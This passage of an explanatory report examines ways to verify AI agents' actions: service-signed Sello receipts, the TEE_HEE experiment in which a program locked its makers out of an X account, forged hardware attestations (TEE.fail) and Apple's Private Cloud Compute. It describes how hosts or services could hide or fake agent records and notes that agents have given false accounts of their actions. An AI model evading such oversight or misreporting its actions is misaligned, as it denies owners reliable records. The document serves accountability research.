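The host also has the token, so it can find the receipt, but it can't alter the receipt or forge another without the shop's signing key. Figuera suggests routinely comparing receipts with the host's log. If the log shows a call without a receipt, Figuera infers that the agent is lying or the service is colluding, but the receipt may also be late or lost. A receipt for a call missing from the host's log is much stronger evidence, because an outside party signed it.

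All this depends on the token's issuer being honest. Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent and the host, but doesn't discuss a dishonest issuer. A host that issued its own tokens could create a second one containing the host's encryption key and have the agent shop with it. The owner would search for the hash of the token it knew about and find nothing wrong.

### Why revocation goes by the log's clock

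Suppose a thief copies the shop's signing key on 3 March, and the shop revokes it on 10 March. On 12 March the thief forges a receipt and dates it 1 February, when the key was still valid.

Sello ignores that date. The registry of services' keys lists a revocation time for each revoked key, and owners reject any receipt signed with that key that the log added at or after that time. The log added the forgery on 12 March, so owners reject it, but the shop's genuine receipts from February stay valid. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft format, doesn't require a log, so under that format alone, the theft of a key years later would cast doubt on every earlier receipt signed with it.

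Anything the thief logged between 3 and 10 March still passes. An owner's copy of the registry may also be up to 24 hours old, in which case the owner would accept newer forgeries until it fetches a new copy. Genuine receipts would fail if the shop had signed them before the revocation but not yet sent them to the log.

The rule also assumes that the thief can't backdate log entries. But Sello lets a service use its own log server, according to the project's readme (reproduced in Pkg Stats' *sello*). A thief who had broken into both the shop and its log server could put old dates on new entries, so someone independent of the shop needs to run the log.

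### What a receipt costs to make and check

Figuera timed the protocol on a laptop with an Apple M2 chip, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts each. Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took 0.28. About one receipt in a hundred took more than 1.5 milliseconds to create. A receipt is 467 bytes however long the order is, because it contains only hashes of the order and the reply.

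At these speeds, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about half a minute. A shop that handled 1,000 calls a second would need nearly half of one processor core to sign the receipts.

The test used a mock log inside the same program, so these times leave out network delays. Figuera didn't measure how long it takes to submit a receipt to a public log. The agent doesn't have to wait for that, since the shop can reply at once and send the receipt in the background. But if the shop's server crashes after replying and before sending the receipt, the sale may have no receipt.

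### Ten valid receipts out of twenty

If the agent made twenty purchases and the log's keeper returns only ten receipts, all ten will pass every check, because each Merkle proof covers only its own entry.

The omission may be innocent. Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public log for software signatures, which doesn't index the header field that Sello searches by. Somebody would have to run a separate index, which could miss entries. The owner might also search one log when the shop used another.

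The surest remedy is for the owner to download the whole log, including everyone else's receipts, and search it locally for its own. A million receipts take up 467 megabytes, which is manageable, but a billion take up 467 gigabytes.

Figuera also suggests sending receipts to several independent logs, so that one dishonest log keeper can't hide a purchase. The signed header names a single log, and owners reject a receipt that comes from any other, so the shop would have to sign a separate receipt for each log.

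Alternatively, the log's keeper could sign search results and declare them complete as of a certain number of entries. The keeper could still lie, but if a missing receipt turned up later, the owner could use the signed statement to prove the lie. Sello's first version includes none of these remedies.

### Actions that leave no receipt

Even a complete set of receipts covers only the services that take part. If the agent pays through a bank that doesn't issue receipts, the log won't show the payment. An owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent was idle or used only services that don't take part.

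Figuera sketches a remedy called heartbeats. The token would name a few services that must issue a receipt every so many seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. A gap would suggest that somebody was suppressing receipts. Figuera concedes that the host could block the heartbeats too, and proposes sending some directly to the owner.

But heartbeats don't seem to address the case of the bank, because the shop's heartbeats would keep arriving on schedule while the agent moved money through a service that signs nothing. The owner's bank statement is a better check on payments, but no comparable record would show the agent emailing the customer list to a stranger through a mail service that doesn't take part.

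### When the service lies

A shop and a host can agree to invent a purchase, and the receipt will look normal. Figuera's defence is to look for corroboration from other firms. A real purchase would probably also involve a payment company and a courier, so a sale that neither had recorded would be suspicious. This works only if those firms issue receipts and aren't part of the scheme, and Figuera doesn't claim that it's a guarantee.

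A shop can also sign the same sale twice. The owner's software merges receipts that have the same key, token, action, hashes and time to the second. A shop could avoid the merge by changing the time on one receipt by a few seconds.

The shop may sign a false receipt without an accomplice. It is independent of the host, but it has a stake in the sale and is the other party in any dispute over what the agent ordered. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, proposes that both sides sign. The buyer's organisation first signs the request and its terms. The seller checks the request and signs a statement that it performed, declined or escalated it. Each side then acknowledges the other's statement, so neither can later claim that the terms were different. If the buyer asked for one scanner and the shop sent ten, the buyer's signed request would show that the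 order was for one.

The design also covers refusals, so a seller can show that it turned down a request that broke its rules, and the buyer can't later claim that nobody answered. If one party can't sign, the transaction can go ahead, but the record must include a notice that it offers less assurance. The draft leaves the exact message format to a later version.

### What strangers can learn from the header

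Anyone can read the receipt's header, which contains the hash of the agent's token. Every service the agent calls sees that token. The shop that sold the scanner could therefore hash the token, search the log for the result, and find out which other services the agent had used and when, though not what it did there.

Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 unpredictable bits, which stops outsiders from guessing them but does nothing about services that already have them. Figuera also suggests private information retrieval, a technique that would let the owner search the log without revealing the searches to the log's keeper. But the log is public, so the shop could still search it. Giving the agent a different token for each service would be more effective, though the owner would have to keep track of them all.

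Encryption also limits what an operator can learn about an agent it doesn't know. The host might point to 500 entries in the log, but only the agent's past owners can read them, so the operator can't tell whether they record successes or refusals. According to the readme, an owner can delegate a viewing key, so past owners could let the operator read their receipts, but the host would probably choose which owners to introduce. If an owner loses its private key, nobody can read its old receipts, because the first version has no means of recovery.

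### Formats that the host's side signs

Most other receipt formats, like Agent Receipts, put the signing key on the host's side. *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt* (Jongerius) describes putting the key in a proxy between the agent's software and the server it calls. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) The format in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) records whether a rule allowed a call. According to Figuera, its accompanying software is also a proxy and signs for whoever runs it.

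Only the host has to adopt this arrangement, and it can cover calls to services that don't support receipts. It can also record actions that the host's rules blocked, which never reach an outside service. Mih's *Agent Action Capsules* (2026) treats records of blocked actions as essential, because a record that contains only successes can't show that the safety checks ever stopped anything.

A dishonest host can still skip the proxy or sign a false record. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) accordingly describes a receipt as showing what an agent "was recorded as doing". *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent custodian keep the host's records so that the host can't edit them afterwards. This protects the records the custodian receives, much as anchoring does.

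In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs a record of what the agent may do, and for how long, before the agent starts. The record goes into a public log. It would show whether the agent had permission to spend $900, but not whether it spent the money.

Service-side signing isn't unique to Sello. Figuera finds that none of seven rival systems has the service sign, but also says that in one of them, Signet, the server receiving the call uses its own key to sign its responses. Sello may still be the only system that combines service-side signing with encryption to the owner and a public log.

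### SCITT and the missing common format

Several of these formats are Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts from Toraman and Emirdag are individual submissions that no IETF working group has adopted, and Emirdag's was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

The IETF has standardised the kind of log that could hold such records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An issuer signs a statement, which may be encrypted, and submits it to a log. The log's keeper checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a signed proof. This proof is called a receipt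 in SCITT, whereas a receipt in Sello is the shop's own statement.

Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency makes dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't prevent them. They don't specify who should sign an agent's record, so both a shop and a host could use a SCITT log. Sello already uses the same signature format as SCITT, but the header Figuera describes lacks the standard field where SCITT requires the issuer and subject to be named. Sello would need a small change before a SCITT log could accept its receipts.

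SCITT's new programming interface, SCRAPI, doesn't yet solve the problem of withheld search results, although Figuera thought it was a step toward a solution. Slides from the SCITT group's July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) show functions for fetching a log's keys, registering a statement and retrieving a receipt by its identifier, but none that searches by token and certifies that the results are complete.

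At the same meeting, Mih reported on a test in which seven independent parties tried to make their agent records work together. Each had devised its own way of turning a record into exact bytes and an identifier. One party learned from a mismatch that it had to hash the raw bytes of an identifier, not its text form. Mih had an interest in the result because Mih was asking the group to adopt a standard for this, but this kind of mismatch does make a genuine record fail a check. Meanwhile, the group's chairs were asking whether to close the group, give it a new mandate or just keep a list of uses. A shop that wanted to sign receipts for agents had no agreed format to follow.

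### Why would a shop sign?

Figuera put Sello's adoption at zero in May 2026, and there is little sign of change since. In November, the latest release on Sello's Python Package Index page was from 16 June and dealt mainly with the service's side of the protocol. The readme on Pkg Stats calls the project an early draft and lists checking live proofs from Rekor as future work. Neither page names a service that issues Sello receipts to real customers.

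Figuera hopes that regulation will help, citing the AI Act's logging duty in Article 12 and its six-month retention duty in Article 26. But these duties apply to providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, and a shop that sells a scanner to an agent is neither. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) links receipts to the same two articles, but its receipts record access-control decisions, which a host can sign without the shop's help.

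Withholding payment might work better. A payment company could hold the shop's $900 until the receipt appeared in the log. AGIRAILS's *Web Receipts* describes a related arrangement. After the transaction settles, a receipt for the provider's work goes online and its hash goes on a blockchain. Because settlement comes first, this arrangement gives the provider no reason to hurry. The receipt also shows the customer's request and the result in readable form, which would be unacceptable for most bookkeeping.

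Figuera also hopes that customers will pay more to deal with services that sign, but only customers who already value receipts would do so. Vouched's *A receipt for everything your AI agent does* urges companies to start using receipts now, but concedes that most everyday AI tools won't adopt them until a regulator or a major contract requires it.

A shop has its own reason to give customers signed receipts, since they help settle disputes, but it doesn't need a public log for that. *attest* (Martinalli, 2026) specifies a signed purchase receipt that the buyer keeps and anyone can check offline. The shop could send one to the owner without going through the host. A log adds an independent date and a copy that the shop can't withdraw. But every Sello receipt identifies the key that signed it, so a rival could count the shop's orders from agents.

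A major contract may be the most realistic way to start using receipts. A large company could require them from the few services where its agents can do the most harm, such as its bank and payroll provider, without waiting for every shop to join.

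## TEE_HEE: proving that a program, not a person, controls an account

A shop's receipt shows what someone ordered with the agent's token, but an employee of the host could have placed the order by hand. Followers of AI accounts on social media have the same doubt about who is in control. In October 2024 two groups tried to remove that doubt for one account on X (formerly Twitter) by giving a program sole control of the account in a way that outsiders could check.

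Nous Research, an AI company, built TEE_HEE with Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots. The program was named after the trusted execution environment (TEE), the technical name for sealed hardware. It posted on X and held an Ethereum wallet. According to the launch post, nobody else, including its makers, could post from the account or spend from the wallet. After seven days, the makers would be able to take the account back.

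The best-known AI account at the time was Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey. According to *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), it obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a token launched by its fans reached a valuation of $1 billion. Nous Research objected that a person still had to copy the chatbot's text to Twitter. Nobody could check whether that person copied it faithfully. A promise to forget the account's password wouldn't have helped, because people can't forget things on purpose.

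### How remote attestation works

Sealed hardware keeps part of a computer's memory off limits to everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere find out what software is running there. TEE_HEE used Intel's version, TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The check has five steps:

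1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. These hashes are the measurements.
2. The program adds a short piece of data of its own, such as its public key.
3. The hardware signs the measurements, the added data and details of its own version.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to Intel's root key.
5. The verifier works out what the measurements of the published software should be, and compares.

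Intel can certify the signing key because it knows either the key or the secret from which the machine derives the key (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

If everything matches, the verifier has evidence that a genuine processor started the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, its maker's signing system and an up-to-date list of approved measurements. The measurements describe what the machine loaded, so they wouldn't reveal an intruder who later took over the running program through a bug.

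One of TEE_HEE's measurements sat in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. It starts as 48 zero bytes, and the hardware hashes each new item into it:

```
r₀ = 48 zero bytes
rᵢ = SHA-384(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)
```

SHA-384 is related to SHA-256 but produces a longer hash. The three items, m₁ to m₃, were hashes of the system's files, the application's settings file and a certificate. The result is a hash chain like Flight Recorder's. Phala is the company behind dstack, the software that ran TEE_HEE's virtual machine. Its *TEE Meme Coin Community* repeats the calculation and reports the same value as in TEE_HEE's attestation.

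### What outsiders could and couldn't check

Nous Research told readers that anybody could download the code, reproduce the measurement and compare. In practice this was only partly true.

The settings file contained passwords for outside services, so the makers couldn't publish it. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof showed that the file with the measured hash named the published version of the program. It didn't reveal the other settings, which can change how a program behaves. A reader would have had to read the code to see which settings it used and what harm an unusual value could do.

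Readers also couldn't confirm that the running operating system matched its source code. They could download and inspect the finished image, but Phala concedes that they couldn't yet rebuild exactly the same image from the source. Hidden changes are much easier to find in source code than in a finished image.

Three further registers in Phala's printout of the attestation are supposed to cover the first software that the machine loads. Two of them contain only zeros, the value that Phala's replay code uses for a register that has recorded nothing. The main measurement may have covered that software instead, but Phala doesn't explain the zeros.

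According to Phala's timeline, the makers announced TEE_HEE at 4:11 p.m. Pacific time and released all the code at 7:19 p.m. For the three hours in between, followers had little to compare the attestation with. Even after that, most of them probably relied on someone else to do the comparison. Apple addresses a similar problem with a public log of approved server software.

### The account handover

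The program could easily get sole control of a wallet by generating the private key inside the sealed hardware and never releasing it. The X account was harder because people controlled it at first, so the program had to lock its developers out.

The program opened a browser with no visible window and asked its makers for an email address and password. The email account was with Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program confirmed that this one had none, then replaced the password with one it had generated. It logged in to X, changed that password too and linked the account to the Cock.li address. It then deleted any phone number, disconnected other apps and ended every open session, any of which could have let the makers back in, for instance through a password reset by text message or a browser that was still logged in.

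Finally, the program obtained an OAuth token, which lets software post without the password. From then on it posted every 30 minutes.

The hardware produced the attestation immediately after the password change, and the program put the account's name in the added data. If the program was running the published code, it could obtain an attestation with that name only after taking over the account.

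### Letting a contract check the attestation

TEE_HEE's makers put the attestation on GitHub, where each reader had to check it separately. A contract on a public chain can check it once for everybody. The host submits the attestation, and the contract verifies the certificates and the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved programs. If these checks pass, the contract records the public key from the added data. An operator's software or another contract can then treat anything signed with that key as coming from the approved program, without checking the attestation again.

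Checking an Intel attestation this way takes about 4 to 5 million gas, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that itself uses sealed hardware. At the prices Flight Recorder assumed, that costs $300 to $375 on Ethereum or 10 to 13 cents on a second-layer chain. A host could anchor only the attestation's hash for about a fiftieth of that, but every reader would then have to check the attestation themselves.

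A recorded key could also make posts easier to trust. Nous Research suggests that an agent could sign each post with its private key, and that readers should treat only signed posts as the agent's. X could still delete a signed post, but it couldn't forge one.

### Who could still interfere

The makers had locked themselves out, but other parties could have written, changed or stopped TEE_HEE's posts.

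| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Intel | Certify a signing key that belongs to no real processor |
| Whoever had the machine | Switch it off |
| X | Delete posts, suspend the account or give it to somebody else |
| Cock.li | Take over the mailbox, then ask X for a new password |
| Authors of the program and of dstack | Leave a hidden way in |
| OpenRouter and the model's provider | Alter the text or refuse to supply it |
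| The makers, after seven days | Log in |

The language model ran outside the sealed hardware, and TEE_HEE's makers said they were trusting OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' AI models, to run it faithfully. They also said they could shut down the one machine involved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same objection to wallets in general. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking anyone, but people can still shut down the model or the servers it depends on.

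Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying similar agents. They write that the "trustless" approach promoters often advertise "often merely relocates trust" to code, hardware or governance. That seems right, though relocating trust can still be useful. To fake a post by TEE_HEE, the host would have needed help from one of the parties in the table, and Intel or X would have had little to gain from helping.

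### How the experiment ended

Within 34 minutes of the announcement, somebody created a token called $TEE. Deep Tide TechFlow's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that the token's market value approached $50 million within six hours of trading and later fell to $20 million. TEE_HEE's makers disowned the token. The attestation describes a program, so it can't show who bought the token or whether the buyers knew the makers. Phala therefore goes too far in claiming that the attestation makes it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token.

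Seven days after launch, around 5 November, the program was due to print the passwords to a log that the human administrator could read. The project's own description, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), lists an irreversible handover as a core requirement of real autonomy, but further down it lists this seven-day recovery as a security feature.

The makers described only the plan, so what actually happened is less certain. The only description of how the experiment ended is *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, a post signed "Dead Chain(aka Ethereum) Anonymous User". It should be read with some caution, because the writer was promoting a rival agent and its token. According to the post, X suspended the account after somebody reported it, which blocked access for six days. The writer also complains that humans had killed the experiment in one day. The two figures could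 both be right if X suspended the account about a day after launch, since the passwords would have stayed locked away for the remaining six days.

If it's accurate, the lock made the suspension worse. The makers could no longer log in to resolve it with X, and any person who took over the account to restore it would have undermined the proof that a program controlled it. X has suspended other AI developers' accounts. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X* describes a suit in which the company behind a popular framework for building agents alleges that X refused to restore its accounts even after it had complied with a cease-and-desist order.

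The competitor's proposed agent, Brick, would avoid X by writing its messages directly to Ethereum, where anyone could copy them to social media. Readers would no longer have to trust X or the email provider, but they would have to trust Amazon, whose isolated servers would run the program.

TEE_HEE's attestation didn't expire when the experiment ended, so its signature would still match today, although the administrator should have had the passwords since November 2024. To check whether an approved program is running now, an operator can send it a fresh random number and ask for a new attestation that includes the number. The operator still has to read the code for provisions such as TEE_HEE's seven-day release.

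### Who wrote the posts?

If the hardware worked and the code was as published, TEE_HEE's makers could prove to strangers that, for up to seven days, they couldn't post from the account themselves. This is stronger evidence than a signature alone, but it covers only how a post reached X and doesn't show where the words came from.

A program could change an account's password, lock out its makers and produce a perfect attestation, yet do nothing more than post whatever text is on a certain web page. A person could then write every post by editing that page. Teleport had already built a legitimate version of this, in which attested code on sealed hardware controls access to someone's X account and lets other people write posts for it under set conditions. Teleport suggests using it to settle a lost bet or to lend an established account to people without a following.

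TEE_HEE's code asked a language model for text, which makes human authorship less likely, but people could still have influenced what the account posted. Somebody chose the prompt, and a prompt can specify a post almost word for word. Readers can judge whether it did if the prompt is in the published code, but not if it's in a hidden setting. Anyone who can get other text in front of the model may also be able to steer it. And because the model ran outside the sealed hardware, an OpenRouter employee could in principle have typed the replies. Running the model in sealed hardware too, or proving which model produced an output, would address that last possibility but not the influence of the prompt.

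A person can also pay for the posts. Brick's design included a tax on trades in its token, paid into the agent's own wallet, and its designer expected this to keep the agent mentioning the token. An attestation could truthfully show that nobody was interfering with the program while it was being paid to advertise an investment.

For the company considering the bookkeeping agent, attestation is most useful for what it shows about the signing key. If the attested program generated the key and never releases it, the host's staff can't have used it to sign a report by hand. The company should then check how text can get into the program. If the code lets an administrator supply a finished report for signing, the signature is little better evidence that the agent wrote the report than it would be without attestation.

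### Who can change the program?

An attestation covers one version of a program, and useful programs need updates. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his system could leave decisions about updates to a single key holder, several key holders together or a vote recorded on a chain. If one person can approve an update alone, that person can replace the program with one they control, and the sealed hardware will protect the new program just as well. The company would have to check the attestation again after every update, or refuse signatures from any version it hadn't approved.

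Doing without updates has its own risks. Language models make mistakes and can be manipulated, and Hu and colleagues argue that shielding a flawed agent from human interference may increase the harm it does. Agents have recently given false accounts of their actions, although a developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues thought AIs wouldn't trick people as humans do. On Spore.fun, agents in sealed hardware create other agents, each of which issues its own token to support itself. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents left behind when the people they act for die. TEE_HEE's seven-day limit weakened its claim to independence but was a sensible precaution.

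### TEE.fail: forged attestations from current servers

On 28 October 2025, about a year after TEE_HEE's launch, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that they could forge the hardware's signed attestations and pass them off as coming from fully up-to-date Intel servers. They needed physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such attacks at around $170,000. They also extracted a secret key from a protected program on a current AMD server.

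A host with this ability could show an operator the measurements of an approved bookkeeping program while running a different one, and could read every password and key the sealed hardware is meant to protect.

The research affected systems in use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month, relies on Intel's hardware to keep its hosts honest. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest host could steal its secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected. They also defeated the protection that Phala's dstack, the software TEE_HEE had run on, gives every application that depends on it. Having a contract verify the attestation instead of a person was no safer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that a forged attestation passed a contract's check on a test network, because the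 contract only checks that the signatures and measurements are in order.

There is no sign that anyone did this to TEE_HEE. But the people trying to prove that they couldn't interfere could also unplug the machine, so they probably had, or could get, physical access to it. Phala's post had said that even hackers with physical access couldn't tamper with the agent, but that no longer holds after TEE.fail.

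Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, states that the research doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view and plans no firmware update. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the weakness in existing processors, so the weakness will last as long as those machines are in use.

The chip makers' position is reasonable, because they designed the server versions for data centres, where the owner of the building keeps intruders out. But Chuang and colleagues observe that many blockchain projects adopted the hardware to avoid having to trust whoever ran the machine. Some let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it produced a valid attestation.

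### Knowing who has the machine

Most projects responded by restricting who could take part. The Ritual employee's overview found that every network that published a response either already had controls on its hosts or added them afterwards. Some newer proposals formalise this. *TEE Anchor* would have organisations endorse particular machines, and Chuang and colleagues mention lists of individual processors known to be in safe places. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends placing the machine with a company that has no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud provider.

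An operator then needs evidence that the machine really is with that company. Ordinary attestation doesn't supply it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a remote customer can't tell where the hardware is, or whether somebody is relaying the answers from another place. The missing piece is a signature from the owner of the data centre. In the first half of 2026, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the main options compared like this:

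| Provider | Does the data centre's owner sign? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro | Yes | No memory encryption, so customers rely on Amazon entirely |
| Microsoft's Azure | Yes | Outsiders can't confirm that Microsoft's layer matches its published code |
| Google Cloud's standard protected machines | No | The same attestation could come from a basement |
| Smaller hosts such as OVH | No | The same |

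Two projects aim to fill the gap. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let any data centre owner vouch for its own processors with a signature, but the tools for it hadn't shipped at the time of the overview. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends people to check that particular machines are where a provider claims. These checks had already begun, but they covered one processor at a time, and outsiders couldn't yet search the alliance's register.

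One reader of the overview asked whether this meant admitting that sealed hardware doesn't work and that everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The author replied that the cloud company's guarded building supplies the protection the processor lacks. The reader has a point, since an operator who accepts this answer is trusting a large company again, but that company usually isn't the agent's host. A host that rents a machine in a guarded data centre can't open the case, so it would need an accomplice on the data centre's staff. A host that keeps the server in its own office needs only the skill and $1,000 of equipment, which a single $40,000 payment would more than cover.

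Guards don't protect against the cloud company itself, or against a government that can compel it to cooperate. Spreading the work over several providers in different countries can help when checking a calculation, because if one of five hosts gives a different answer, the discrepancy shows. But an agent like TEE_HEE depends on keeping an account password secret, so extra copies would make it less secure, because every host that has one is another place to steal the password from.

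Better hardware could eventually reduce the need for guards. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open chip designs that outsiders could inspect, and on a signing chip that recreates its key from tiny irregularities in the silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy those irregularities. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme.

The signatures are now a worry too. Intel's attestations use P-256, one of the 256-bit elliptic curves that came under suspicion in December 2026. If somebody has found a practical way to break that curve, they could forge an attestation from anywhere, however well the machine is guarded.

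## Apple Private Cloud Compute: refusing servers whose software is not publicly logged

Apple has automated the kind of check that TEE_HEE left to its followers. When an Apple Intelligence request is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac, the device uses Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a fleet of servers that run larger AI models. The device first looks for the server's software in a public log and won't send the request if the software isn't there.

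The log is a transparency log run by Apple, not a blockchain. Apple also built the original servers and wrote both their software and the software on the device that does the checking. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, explains that a large model has to read a request in unencrypted form, and that users of an ordinary cloud service can't tell whether a new version of its software has started recording what they type. Apple wanted a log so that outsiders could inspect the software and know that the servers were running what they had inspected.

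### One request, from release to reply

Suppose somebody asks their phone to summarise a long contract, and the phone needs a server's help. The first three steps happen before the request:

1. Apple builds a release of the server software and measures it by hashing its code.
2. Apple adds the measurements to the log.
3. A server starts up. Its hardware allows only code that Apple has signed, and produces an attestation that links the server's public key to the measurements of that code.
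4. The phone asks for a server. A load balancer, which spreads requests across the fleet, offers a small group of servers that are likely to be free.
5. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the releases in the log.
6. The phone encrypts the contract, then encrypts the key to it so that only the servers that passed can unlock it.
7. One of those servers decrypts the contract, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the user's data.

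A server that fails the check gets no usable key, so it couldn't read the contract even if the encrypted request reached it. If every available server fails, the contract stays on the phone. Phones would also refuse servers running a legitimate update that Apple had mistakenly failed to log.

PCC also hides who is asking. An outside company relays the request so that Apple doesn't see the phone's internet address, and the load balancer gets nothing that identifies the user. An attacker who captured one server therefore couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it. As a hypothetical example, if phones encrypted each request for ten servers out of 10,000, all equally likely, the captured server could read at most one request in a thousand. An attacker who wanted one person's contracts would have to put bad software on a large part of the fleet, which somebody is more likely to notice.

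### Who could notice a malicious release?

Logging a release lets people find it but doesn't make it safe. If somebody with Apple's signing keys logged a release that copied every contract to an outside address, phones would accept it. Users would then depend on people who inspect what Apple publishes.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the server software, with only minor changes, on a Mac. Researchers can list the releases, check the log's consistency, and download, run and inspect the programs in each release. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

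Apple publishes the compiled programs for every production release, but it publishes source code only for some security-critical parts, under a licence that limits its use. Those parts include the code that checks attestations on the user's device and the filter that limits what a server's logs can reveal. Researchers have to read machine code to inspect the rest.

Apple promises to publish a release's software within 90 days of logging it, or when relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Until then, outsiders may have only the software's measurements, so a malicious release could run for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it. The logged measurements would prevent Apple from later passing off a clean version as the one that ran, and if Apple never published the software, the log would contain an unexplained entry. This makes a secret release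 risky for whoever made it, but may not stop the release in time to protect anyone.

The more serious weakness is that Apple controls so much of the system. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security firm, notes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could in principle certify a machine that misreports its software, and it could also remove the check from its devices in an update. Apple's two launch documents describe consistency checks by researchers but no independent witnesses who sign the log, so users have less protection if Apple shows one phone a different log from everyone else's. The arrangement protects best against a careless engineer, a rogue employee or an intruder who lacks the signing keys.

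Outside supervision helps a little. An observer from another organisation monitors the inspection of new servers when they reach the data centre, and Apple had EY examine the controls it uses to prepare them. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that those controls were effective in the year to 30 April 2026. Each server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and Apple's tools also compare its measurements with the log at that stage. EY didn't test the physical security that three other data-centre companies provide for PCC, and it states that only a few specified groups may rely on the report.

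### A flaw in properly logged software

Software can be correctly logged and still contain a security flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes a flaw that its researcher Drinor found in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. An attacker with enough control over the setup could write files with full administrative rights and redirect some of the server's operational data, including data about the model's work, to their own machine. Apple awarded Drinor $150,000.

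Apple describes the flaw more mildly in the public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), which states that an attacker in a privileged position on the network may be able to leak sensitive information and that release 5E290.3 fixes the problem.

A phone's check couldn't have caught this flaw, because it was in software that Apple had written, signed and logged. Publication did help, since Drinor found the flaw with Apple's research environment, and the published source code showed that a function meant to validate part of the setup was empty. But the public record lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected. If that is literally true, the flaw may have been in software open to inspection for about a year and a half, from October 2024, when Apple released the research tools to everyone, to May 2026, the date of the record.

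### Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own hardware. In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some new work, including tasks in which the AI uses tools, would run in Google Cloud on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple had also built its newest models with the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple still controls the software, and its devices still trust only releases it has approved.

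The Intel processors use TDX, the protection whose attestations researchers forged in 2025 with physical access to a server. Apple doesn't rely on TDX alone. It requires the attestation for any component that could leak users' data to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, and it keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet. A forger with one Intel server would probably fail both checks. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Apple and Google also wrote the software layer beneath the protected virtual machines as open source, so outsiders can inspect that too.

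flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what the servers run. This is correct about the source code, but it leaves out what the device does check. The attestation ties a server to a particular finished program, and Apple has committed to publishing those programs for Google Cloud as well. Researchers can inspect the right program, though not in its most readable form.

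Timing may be a bigger problem. Apple said in June that the Google Cloud version would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that by early July some apps on the existing iOS 26 already used Google's servers, after a pop-up asked for the user's permission. Some people's data may therefore have gone to Google Cloud before all the protections were in place. Apple promised to publish an updated security guide and details of its research programme on Google Cloud later in 2026.

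### WhatsApp and Google's own service

In a June 2026 talk, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, described four levels of security for cloud AI, numbered 0 to 3. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that outsiders can verify the software only from level 2 up. Two other large companies have built versions of this.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes servers that summarise WhatsApp messages. As in Apple's system, the user's device compares the server's measurements with a log before it connects, but an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps the log. This improves on Apple's arrangement because Meta can't rewrite the log alone.

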